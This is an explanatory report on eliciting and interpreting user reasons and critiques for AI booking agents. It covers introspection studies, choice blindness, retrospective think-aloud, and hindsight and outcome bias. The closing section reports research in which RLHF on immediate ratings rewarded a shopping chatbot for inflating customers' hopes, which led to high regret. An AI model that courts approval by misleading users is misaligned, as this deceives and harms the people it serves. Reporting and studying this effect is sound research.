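The study by Morris and colleagues doesn't refute the stocking experiment, though, because its participants reported on attributes that were printed in front of them. Someone might accurately report how much weight they gave each of the nine attributes and never notice that they favoured whichever home appeared on the right. Morris and colleagues caution that most real choices don't come in tables, and that people may find it harder to report the influence of factors that aren't spelled out. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. And participants described their approach to 100 choices,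 whereas a designer who asks "why did you reject that one?" wants an explanation of a single choice.

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the measured traits reliably predicted it, including people's ratings of their own self-insight. Designers therefore can't identify the users who give reliable reasons by asking them how well they know themselves.

Flight search is a fairly favourable case, because a results page lists fares, times and stops much as the tables in these experiments listed the attributes of homes. A traveller can probably say that fares matter more to them than stops, but may be less able to say that a cramped cabin in a photograph put them off, or that they chose a flight because it was last in the list.

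### Jams, courses and posters

Giving reasons for a preference can also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked, and asked some of the students to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who didn't analyse their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.55). For students who did, the correlation was only 0.11, according to Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*. In a classroom-style version shown by JoVE, which publishes videos of scientific methods, the average correlation was near 0.60 for people who only rated the jams and below 0.20 for those who gave reasons.

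In their second study, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students which college courses they wanted to take. Some students analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike. Designers may therefore not avoid the problem by replacing "why?" with a thorough questionnaire about each option.

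Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for matters of taste, because a student who likes a jam that experts rate poorly hasn't made a mistake. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore used people's own later satisfaction as the test.

In one experiment, 43 female students looked at five posters, including a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones (such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break"). About half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their choice of degree and their career plans. All the students then rated the posters and, with the experimenter out of the room, picked one to take home. Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% (20 of 21) took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% (14 of 22) of those who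 had.

About three weeks later, a different experimenter phoned the students and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining these answers, where the average student scores about zero, those who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

Wilson and colleagues attribute the change to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. Students wrote an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. Yet students who gave no reasons clearly preferred the paintings, so the paintings' appeal seems to have been harder to describe. The students who gave reasons then adopted the opinion their reasons implied. The favourability of a student's written reasons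 correlated at 0.93, on average, with her ratings of the posters afterwards. Once the posters were on the wall, the students presumably stopped thinking about their reasons and went back to judging posters as they normally did.

If this explanation is right, students who gave reasons but still chose a painting should have been as satisfied as those who chose one without giving reasons, since giving reasons had not changed their choice. But their satisfaction score was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the other group. The difference may mean little, because the groups were small and depended partly on what students chose. Still, the experiment is better evidence that giving reasons lowers satisfaction than of how it does so.

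A satisfaction question in the same session would have missed the problem, because just before they chose, students who had given reasons rated their favourite poster at least as highly as students who hadn't. A test of an agent could miss it in the same way. A traveller who has just explained that price matters most may keep choosing cheap flights for the rest of the interview and approve of an agent that does the same, then regret the choice on the day of travel, when they have to be up at 5 a.m.

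People who know a subject well seem less likely to change their preferences when asked to give reasons. Among students who had taken few art courses, giving reasons lowered the average rating of the paintings from 7.39 to 5.56 on a nine-point scale and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.63 to 6.08. Among students with more art courses, the average rating of the paintings hardly changed (6.25 and 6.50). The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant and was based on 35 students. Still, it agrees with an earlier study of political attitudes by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, in which only people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind tend to support the opinion they already hold.

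Wilson and colleagues also expect the effect to be weak for something like a can opener, because people have few plausible reasons for liking one, and those are probably the real ones. They cite evidence that people can focus on how they feel about something, without explaining why, and keep the same attitude. In an interview about an agent, this favours asking "How do you feel about this itinerary?" rather than "Why don't you like it?"

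### Reasons for choices people never made

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants reported the switch only 13% of the time. In most of the trials where they didn't report it, they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

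Researchers have since found similar results with tastes, smells, sounds and answers to moral and political questions. Detection rates vary a lot. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes researchers had made to their ratings. Some studies also report lasting effects on attitudes, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can show a stronger preference for the substituted option within seconds. If an agent booked the wrong flight and then asked "why did you choose this one?", the traveller might supply a reason and come to like the flight a little more.

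Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice the switch and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the program switched the chosen photograph in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They picked out 83% of the switches they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been switched. Their pupils had also widened more after switches, even unreported ones, than in normal trials. Some participants thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

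The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original material. The 23 participants reported 60% of the switches at the time, but later picked out only 29% of the ones they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues attribute this partly to how hard unfamiliar faces are to remember. That is plausible, but some participants may really not have noticed the switches. The wider pupils don't settle whether they noticed, because an earlier study also found wider pupils and interpreted them as a sign of mental effort without awareness.

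People also tend to notice more switches when the choice matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the switches, and another in which people caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents spoke up about only one switch in ten, whether or not the choice was relevant to them. They said afterwards that they had noticed more than half.

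These criticisms weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they do little to restore confidence in the reasons people give. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, ten people never reported a switch, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them, even though they knew it was the wrong one. An agent designer reading the transcript would have found a sensible explanation of a preference the person didn't have, whether the person was fooled or just being polite.

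### A flight rejected for the wrong reason

Suppose a traveller would pay up to $1,060 for a trip, but dislikes leaving before 7 a.m. as much as paying another $150. The agent proposes a $980 flight that leaves at 6:05 a.m. To the traveller, this is as bad as paying $1,130, so they turn it down. When the agent asks why, they say "too expensive", though they would have paid $980 for a flight that left at 10 a.m.

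Price is an obvious reason to reject a flight, and it may come to mind more easily than a vague reluctance about a morning flight. An agent that takes that explanation literally adds a rule to its specification that the flight must cost less than $980, and its next search finds two flights.

| Flight | Fare | Fare plus $150 if before 7 a.m. | Would the traveller accept it? | Does the new rule allow it? |
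|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:50 a.m. | $940 | $1,090 | No | Yes |
| 10:15 a.m. | $1,040 | $1,040 | Yes | No |

The agent follows the traveller's explanation exactly and buys the 5:50 flight, which has the same fault as the one they rejected. If early flights tend to be cheaper, the rule will keep steering the agent towards them. The traveller may also complain about the price again, and the agent will then lower the limit to $940 and exclude even more flights they would have liked.

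"Too expensive" was partly true. At $900 the traveller would have taken the 6:05 flight, because $900 plus $150 is below their limit. Both the fare and the departure time contributed to the rejection, just as both the word pair and the mother's detergent may have contributed to "Tide". The mistake was treating a partial explanation of one rejection as a rule for every flight.

The agent could have checked the explanation by changing one thing at a time. The traveller would still have rejected the 6:05 flight at $60 less, because the early departure would have made it feel like $1,070, but they would have accepted a ten o'clock flight at the original $980. Those two quick answers would have pointed to the departure time even if the traveller didn't know why they had rejected the first flight.

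### When reasons can be trusted

Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often give the right reason. They expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, someone hit by a stranger will know why they dislike him.

People are most clearly able to say why they chose something when they followed an explicit rule. A driver who says they stopped because the traffic light was turning red is almost certainly right. Nisbett and Wilson expect university admissions officers and car mechanics to describe their judgements fairly well too, because they have learned which factors should count and get feedback on whether they are applying them. A traveller who says "my employer won't reimburse fares above $1,000" is also following an explicit rule. The agent can apply it to every future business trip, and a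 designer can check it against the employer's policy. People can usually state such rules before they see any options, so designers may not need to ask for them as explanations afterwards.

People also know things about their own history that an outsider doesn't. A traveller who rejects an itinerary might say they avoid one of its airports because they have missed two connections there. They can report the missed connections as fact. It is less certain that this is why they rejected the itinerary, but the explanation gives the agent something specific to test.

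People's stated reasons are less trustworthy when the likely influence is one they would find silly or wouldn't think of, such as the order of a list, the option they saw just before, or something missing. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the details and fill the gaps with general theories. A designer who wants to know whether the order of results affects bookings should shuffle the results and see what people choose.

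The outsider test is also easy to run on the explanations users give an agent. A designer could show a language model an itinerary that a user rejected, without the user's comment, and ask it to guess why a typical traveller would turn it down. The designer could then compare how well the guesses and the users' own explanations predict which itineraries the same users reject next. If the guesses predict just as well, asking users why they rejected an itinerary has added nothing to the specification.

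## What people recall and add when they comment afterwards

In a retrospective think-aloud, a traveller explains their choices after booking, so a researcher can ask "why?" without affecting the booking. But giving reasons may still change what the traveller wants next time, as the poster experiment showed.

A traveller who comments afterwards has to rely on memory. Willis and McDonald (2016), in *Retrospective protocols in usability testing*, note that people can forget, generalise, invent and rationalise. A traveller who compared six itineraries might run them together and say "I always check the layover first", report a worry they never had about a connection, or give a sensible reason for an accidental click. They may also leave things out on purpose, for instance if they think the researcher has a stake in the website.

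### Recordings, eye movements and delays

Most researchers play back a recording of the screen as a reminder. All 24 participants in Willis and McDonald's study relied on it, and one said she would otherwise have forgotten the first couple of tasks. A recording may also help evaluators find problems. In one study reviewed by Hertzum, evaluators of a simple game found an average of 6.0 problems per participant when participants watched a recording, and 4.3 when participants only answered questions. Hertzum considers it risky to do without a reminder, especially if the session turns into something like an interview.

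Some researchers add the person's eye movements to the recording, usually as a moving marker, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Eye tracking in retrospective think-aloud usability testing*, Elbabour, Alhadreti and Mayhew tested recordings with and without eye movements with 24 people. The eye movements helped people recall details and helped evaluators find more problems, mostly minor ones. Elling and colleagues, however, found no difference in the number or types of problems.

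A recording can also show people things they missed while working, as fourteen of Willis and McDonald's participants said it had. "I saw the answer to task three during the video of task four," one said. Suppose a traveller watches a replay of their search and says "there was a nonstop for $60 more". They may have seen that flight during the search and decided against it, or they may have noticed it only in the replay. If they decided against it, an agent should probably not book such flights for them, but if they missed it, perhaps it should.

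A delay of one day seems to do little harm to the usefulness of comments. Ohnemus and Biers compared people who commented immediately with people who commented 24 hours later, and found no difference in how long they talked or how valuable designers considered their remarks. They didn't test whether the comments were accurate, though, and some researchers wait much longer. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* (Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues, 2023), seven doctors in their first year of specialist training thought aloud while they examined older emergency patients. They then read the transcript and commented on it, an average of 16 days later and in one case after 44 days. This let them add thoughts they had kept to themselves in front of the patient. But the researchers also asked for the reasons behind each action, then merged both transcripts into one, so thoughts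 from the bedside and explanations from weeks later count as the same kind of evidence.

People's overall judgments may be more stable over time than their memories of single moments. Boyd, Bond and colleagues used a standard usability questionnaire in two studies with 212 people, over periods of three weeks to six months, and found no evidence that time biased the ratings. Emotions are harder to recall accurately. *Mind the Gap!* reports a significant discrepancy between the emotions people reported during an event and afterwards. One response is cued-recall debriefing. *Do You Feel the Same?* (Bruun, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes this as immersing people in the event again until their emotional responses are comparable to the original ones.

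Commenting sooner has its own drawback, because it can change how people work. Willis and McDonald gave each participant six tasks on each of two museum websites. Participants commented after every task on one site and only after all six on the other. Commenting after every task produced more explanations (a median of 12.5 compared with 8.5), and participants believed these comments were more accurate. But they also spent an average of 144 seconds on a task instead of 121, clicked more, and strayed from the correct route 5.1 times instead of 2.0.

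Everyone in that experiment knew they would have to comment. Three people said they had been trying to remember what they were doing, and six said they had explored more when they had to comment after each task. One was looking for something to say to avoid sitting in silence. The interruptions may also have slowed people down, but a retrospective report can still affect how people do a task if they know it is coming. Willis and McDonald suggest that researchers who want comments straight after a task should perhaps ask for them only once per session, and give the instruction after the task is over.

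### How the two kinds of session compare

Hertzum pooled 29 usability studies containing 42 comparisons of concurrent and retrospective thinking aloud. Most participants were able-bodied adults using websites or other simple systems, with an evaluator in the room. In the table, a positive number means the figure was higher in retrospective sessions. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data. If the interval includes zero, it is unclear which kind of session had the higher figure.

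| Measure | Comparisons | Effect | In plain words, for retrospective sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 16 | 0.04 [−0.06, 0.14] | 4% higher in relative terms (from 6% lower to 15% higher) |
| Time on tasks | 9 | −0.43 [−0.64, −0.21] | Shorter by 0.43 standard deviations |
| Total session time | 6 | 2.09 [−0.48, 4.67] | Longer by about two standard deviations, but very uncertain |
| Problems found per user | 14 | −0.07 [−0.52, 0.37] | Nearly the same average |
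| Share of known problems found | 16 | −0.14 [−0.38, 0.09] | 13% lower in relative terms (from 32% lower to 9% higher) |
| Share of remarks that explain something or describe a problem | 4 | 1.27 [−1.31, 3.85] | Higher, but very uncertain |
| Share of remarks that recommend a design change | 4 | 2.78 [−5.18, 10.75] | Higher, but very uncertain |

In four of the studies, the standard deviation (how much users differ from one another) was around six minutes for a set of tasks that took about 25 minutes, so the difference in task time is roughly two and a half minutes. This is the only statistically significant effect in the table, and it fits the earlier evidence that talking slows people down. People who talked while they worked were about as successful as people who worked in silence. But the success rate measures whether people found the right page, and a traveller could find a suitable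 flight in both kinds of session while choosing a different one in each.

Commenting afterwards usually uses up the time saved on the task. In a test of a data tool for physicians, the total time rose from 50 minutes to 87. Showing people their chat history instead of a video avoided this in one study, where both kinds of session took about 19 minutes.

Hertzum concludes that choosing concurrent or retrospective sessions has "no effect" on the number of problems or the share found, but the individual studies disagree sharply. One study of a university website found 16.8 problems per user in concurrent sessions and 9.0 in retrospective ones. Another, on municipal websites, found 13.1 and 16.0. Hertzum treats any non-significant average effect of 0.15 or less as no effect, however wide its interval. If users typically differ by about three problems, the interval here allows for anything from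 one and a half fewer problems per user to one more. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that either method is consistently better or that the two are equally good.

### More explanations, or less narration

Hertzum also concludes that people probably give more explanations, problem descriptions and design recommendations afterwards, and describe their actions more while they work. This is plausible, since people who have finished a task have time to reflect on it. But the evidence is thin, because none of the pooled differences is statistically significant and each comes from three or four studies with at most 90 users in total. The share of explanations and problem descriptions rose in two studies, from 14% to 44% of remarks and from 29% to 50%, but hardly changed in the other two. A fifth study, by Bowers and Snyder, found more explanations afterwards but didn't report the numbers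 needed to include it in the pooled results.

The effect for design recommendations looks enormous mainly because of one study, in which recommendations rose from 0.4% to 5.8% of remarks. The participants in that study differed so little from one another that this increase amounts to more than ten standard deviations.

These figures are also shares of what people said, and the share of explanations can rise while their number falls. In the study by McDonald, Zhao and Edwards, where the share rose from 14% to 44%, participants made an average of 156 remarks while working and 31 afterwards. That is about 22 explanations and problem descriptions during the task and 14 after it. The same people did both, so they may not have repeated what they had already said. But in this study at least, the share rose mostly because people narrated less afterwards.

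Comments made afterwards may still reveal things that an observer can't see. *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols*, by van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens, compared the two methods in tests of an online library catalogue. Both kinds of session uncovered about 14 problems per person, but the number found only through what people said averaged 0.5 in the concurrent sessions and 4.5 in the retrospective ones. If this difference held generally, it would matter for specifications, because a dislike of long layovers may never show up as a visible mistake. But the pooled result from five comparisons is inconclusive, and one of them clearly shows the opposite.

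The study closest to AI agents tested a voice assistant that expressed emotions. Explanations and problem descriptions made up 32% of remarks both during use and afterwards, while design recommendations were more common during use (22%) than afterwards (15%). Asking people to comment later may therefore not produce more reasons or suggestions about an agent.

In a study with frail older people, researchers stopped three of the five retrospective sessions because participants found it stressful to watch their own mistakes. On average, though, people found thinking aloud about equally easy and natural in both kinds of session.

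### How accurate the comments are

Guan and colleagues found an 88% match between retrospective comments and eye movements, which is the most direct support for such comments. In most of the mismatches, people had looked at the element but put it at the wrong point in the sequence.

However, the match covers only what people mentioned, so studying a fare for ten seconds without speaking of it wouldn't change the score. Eye movements also can't confirm people's reasons, and Willis and McDonald note that about a third of the remarks were explanations. They add that the tasks were more like those in psychology experiments than those in usability tests.

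Even if people's later comments matched their eye movements perfectly, the comments would reveal little about what they want. A traveller might look at a $1,100 nonstop flight for several seconds because it is tempting, the price seems outrageous, or the arrival time is hard to read. The comment "I looked at the nonstop" would be accurate in all three cases, but an agent should book the flight in at most one of them.

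McDonald, Zhao and Edwards found inaccuracies in only 2.4% of retrospective remarks, even though their participants had no recording to watch. Most were instances of forgetting. In the coding scheme that Willis and McDonald adapted from that study, forgetting means that people admit they can't remember something or aren't sure of a detail. A count based on this definition would miss anything people had forgotten completely or misremembered with confidence. Willis and McDonald found a similarly low rate of forgetting and guesswork (3%), but 15 of their 24 participants said they had been aware of generalising when they commented on six tasks together.

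Older laboratory results look much worse. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, students who commented afterwards and saw only their own answer made 25% to 74% fewer statements than students who talked while working. Those who saw an addition problem again made more, which suggests they were redoing the sum.

Both sets of results can be right, because people can forget a great deal and still be accurate about the rest. If a traveller considers ten things and later reports four of them correctly, the report is accurate but omits 60% of their thoughts. The participants also had different reminders. A replay of a website visit shows each page a person opened, whereas the answer to a sum shows none of the steps behind it. Retrospective comments are therefore most trustworthy about visible actions and least trustworthy about brief mental comparisons.

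*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared thinking aloud during a decision with commenting afterwards. People made fewer remarks afterwards and revealed less about the steps between seeing the options and choosing one, but they said more about the final choice. A specification often needs to include how people compared the options. For example, a traveller might explain at length why they took the 10:15 flight but leave out the 7:40 they nearly booked. An agent working only from that explanation would have no second choice to book if the 10:15 were full.

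### When an agent did the work

In all the studies that Hertzum pooled, people commented on tasks they had done themselves. A traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight and then goes to lunch has no memory of the search. If they later read in the agent's record that it rejected an $1,100 fare with a short layover and paid $900 for one with a 20-hour layover, they may say it should have bought the $1,100 one. They form that judgement while reading the record, because they had never seen the $1,100 fare before.

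A recording reminds people of a task they did themselves, but people who delegated the task learn what happened from the record. Willis and McDonald's participants sometimes reacted to things they were seeing for the first time, whereas everything in an account of an agent's search is new to the person reading it. The record is also more selective than a video of one's own screen. If it leaves out a $1,100 fare that the agent passed over, the traveller can't object to that choice.

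The accuracy checks above therefore don't apply here. The traveller didn't do the search, so researchers have no eye movements to compare with the comment. The comment may still be very useful, because it adds an objection to the layover that the original instruction left out. To test it, researchers should instead check whether it predicts what the traveller accepts next time.

People can recall their own part in the work, such as writing the instruction, reading a progress message or approving a payment. Shome and colleagues' participants watched the agent, so they could have recalled what they expected it to do. The users of the AI search tool had been taking their own notes, so their comments were a retrospective think-aloud in the full sense. A single review of an agent's work can contain several kinds of remark, each needing a different check.

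| What the traveller says | Kind of remark | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I wrote 'cheapest' because I was thinking about my budget." | Memory of giving the instruction | Compare it with what they said or wrote at the time |
| "I saw the message about the layover and ignored it." | Memory of watching the agent | Check whether the message appeared and whether they opened it |
| "I'd have paid $200 more for the shorter trip." | Fresh judgement | Offer similar choices later |

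Calling the whole review a "retrospective think-aloud" obscures how the third remark differs from the first two and encourages designers to borrow the wrong instruction. Willis and McDonald asked people to "recall the thoughts you had when you completed each task". Someone who delegated the task had no such thoughts and may make some up to be polite. *Critique* is a more accurate name for comments on the agent's actions, and "What do you think of this step?" is a better question.

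Before showing the record, a designer should ask what the traveller had in mind when they wrote "cheapest". A traveller who has just read about the 20-hour layover may believe they had cared about layovers all along.

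## How knowing the outcome affects critique of an agent

Suppose an agent buys a traveller a non-refundable flight to a meeting. A week before departure, the organisers cancel the meeting, and the airline keeps the money. When a designer asks what the agent did wrong, the traveller writes "always buy refundable". This rule might be good advice, or the traveller might be blaming the agent for bad luck.

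The cancellation can affect this comment in several ways. The traveller may now think it was more likely than it seemed when the agent bought the ticket, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Or the traveller may accept that the risk was only 10% but still judge the decision more harshly because it went badly, which is called *outcome bias*. But people also learn from outcomes. If this is the third meeting to fall through this year, the risk was probably higher than 10%, and the agent should account for that before it books again.

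The comment reads the same in all of these cases. Most of the evidence for telling them apart comes from psychology experiments in which people judged historical events or other people's decisions.

### How likely it seemed beforehand

The best-known experiments on hindsight bias are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the description. Others also read which of four possible outcomes had supposedly happened, and most of them were given a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

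In one group of students, those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

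The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave a relevance rating of 5.78 out of 7 to the fact that the officers learned caution after "sharp reverses". Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A traveller's explanation of what the agent should have noticed may also change with the outcome.

Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to predict events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened.

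Later research suggests a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two effects are similar in size, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations.

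Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are from 2024 and 2025. The pooled results make it likely that the bias exists, but it may not explain a particular user's complaint about an agent.

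### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

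The same students rated both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore showed each of 692 people only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the decision to operate was also rated lower when the operation failed (0.88 compared with 1.66), even though the failed operation had a 2% risk of death and the successful one had an 8% risk.

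These effects are much larger than the average for hindsight bias. But they come from a single medical story, and a failed heart operation is more dramatic than a wasted plane ticket. Baron and Hershey also tested small sums of money. Forty students rated a man's decision to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the decision scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

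Even the result of the option the man didn't take affected the score. When he accepted the $200, his decision scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Someone reading an agent's record might similarly mark down a sensible purchase after seeing that a rejected fare later fell by $150.

In another experiment, which comes closer to delegation, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 for every red card. The classmate made two choices and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and one became less willing. After two losses, five of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. In some of these stories, the losing classmate had chosen better, by abandoning an unknown deck after it produced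 a black card. All the students were taking Baron's course on decision making.

People disagree about whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, seven of the eight students asked said they shouldn't, yet those seven still rated successful decisions higher. In Aiyer and colleagues' much larger sample, only 44 people took that view, and they showed the same bias. Most users will probably see nothing wrong with judging an agent by its results, so a warning about bias may seem irrelevant to them.

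### The non-refundable ticket

Suppose the non-refundable ticket costs $200 less than a refundable one, and there is a 10% chance that the traveller will have to cancel and lose $900. The saving is certain and the loss is not, so the expected gain is:

$200 − (0.10 × $900) = $110

Suppose the agent buys this ticket for 1,000 travellers. About 900 of them fly and are $200 better off. The other 100 cancel and are each $700 worse off, because they lose $900 after saving $200. Together, the travellers gain about $110,000.

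Travellers who lose money have more reason to comment. Say 60 of the 100 who cancelled write "always buy refundable", while 18 of the 900 who flew write to praise the low fare. The designer receives 78 comments, 77% of them in favour of refundable tickets. A language model writing a specification from these comments has no information about the 922 travellers who wrote nothing. If the specification follows the majority, the next 1,000 travellers will pay $200,000 extra to avoid $90,000 in losses.

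Hindsight bias makes the rule look more reasonable than it is. Fischhoff estimated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. A 10% chance of cancelling (odds of 1 to 9) would then seem like about 18% (2 to 9), which cuts the apparent gain from $110 to $36. The ticket would still be worth buying, since it breaks even at a 22% chance of cancelling ($200 ÷ $900). Outcome bias could then lead someone who would have narrowly approved the purchase to complain about it.

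The cancellation is also evidence about the traveller, and the agent should use it. Suppose nine in ten travellers cancel 10% of their trips, and the rest cancel 30%. A new customer then has a 12% chance of cancelling. After one cancellation, the chance that this customer is a frequent canceller rises from 10% to 25%, and the chance that they cancel the next trip rises to 15%. The chance of cancelling the next trip is 20% after two straight cancellations and 25% after three, and only the third raises it above the break-even point. One lost fare therefore isn't enough to justify always buying refundable tickets, though that may be the right rule for someone who keeps cancelling.

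Some travellers can't afford to lose $900, so they would be right to pay $110 for a refundable ticket as insurance. They would have wanted one even before the meeting was cancelled, but a designer who hears from them only after a loss can't tell this lasting preference from disappointment.

The same thing can happen with other rules. After one bad connection, a user may ask for "never less than three hours between flights", and after one late arrival, "always fly the day before". Each rule would have prevented the last misfortune, but nobody sees the time and money it would waste on all the trips where nothing would have gone wrong. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gave them little information.

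### What happens when people work with AI

Few studies have looked for these biases in people's judgements of AI, and the ones closest to the ticket example are more about AI that advises people or works with them than AI that acts on their behalf.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) report in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* that people who got better results while working with an agent rated it as more able, more benevolent and more honest. Everyone had the same agent, and the differences in results came from the users' own behaviour. A user might therefore review an agent very favourably because of their own good performance.

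Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people change after a bad result. They analysed 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and another how many to send to attack. Players decided for themselves and saw their final score at the end of each round. Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence, and sending aircraft out late and gradually tended to work best.

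After a bad round, players who kept the same defence often delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. After heavy losses, they also shifted more towards defensive play than after big wins (p = 0.043). With a looser definition of wins and losses, the difference was not significant (p = 0.135).

This is an imperfect test of outcome bias because the sample was small and the scores gave real information about how well a strategy worked, so it made sense to change something. But it suggests that critiques can also go wrong in choosing what to change. A traveller who loses money may correctly conclude that the agent needs a different rule and then change the wrong rule.

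### When early feedback is worse

So far the evidence favours asking for critique before anyone knows the result, but *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case for asking afterwards. The paper examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People who judge advice before acting on it have to predict whether it will help them. The chatbot's words influence that prediction, so training can reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes instead of helping them.

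Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots for an online shop. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution and can see three options, but only the chatbot knows their features. To produce the training data, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and said which of two shops it preferred. For one version of the chatbot, the model answered right after the purchase decision, while for the other it first learned whether the item met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, because a model simulates the outcome and nobody has to make a bad purchase.

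Next, 200 people shopped with one of two chatbots, both based on the small model Llama-3-8B and trained with direct preference optimisation. Each of the ten shopping scenarios had ten people per chatbot. People asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. This choice served as the measure of regret.

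| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility was −1 for an item that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the person paid, so the best possible score was 1.

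Before customers knew the outcome, they were equally satisfied with the two chatbots. Afterwards, satisfaction with the first fell by more than a point (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), while satisfaction with the second did not change significantly (p = 0.90). The second chatbot also led to higher later satisfaction and true utility (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each) and less regret (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵). Early ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase served the customer for the second chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the first (p = 0.47), presumably because the second gave people more accurate information to judge by.

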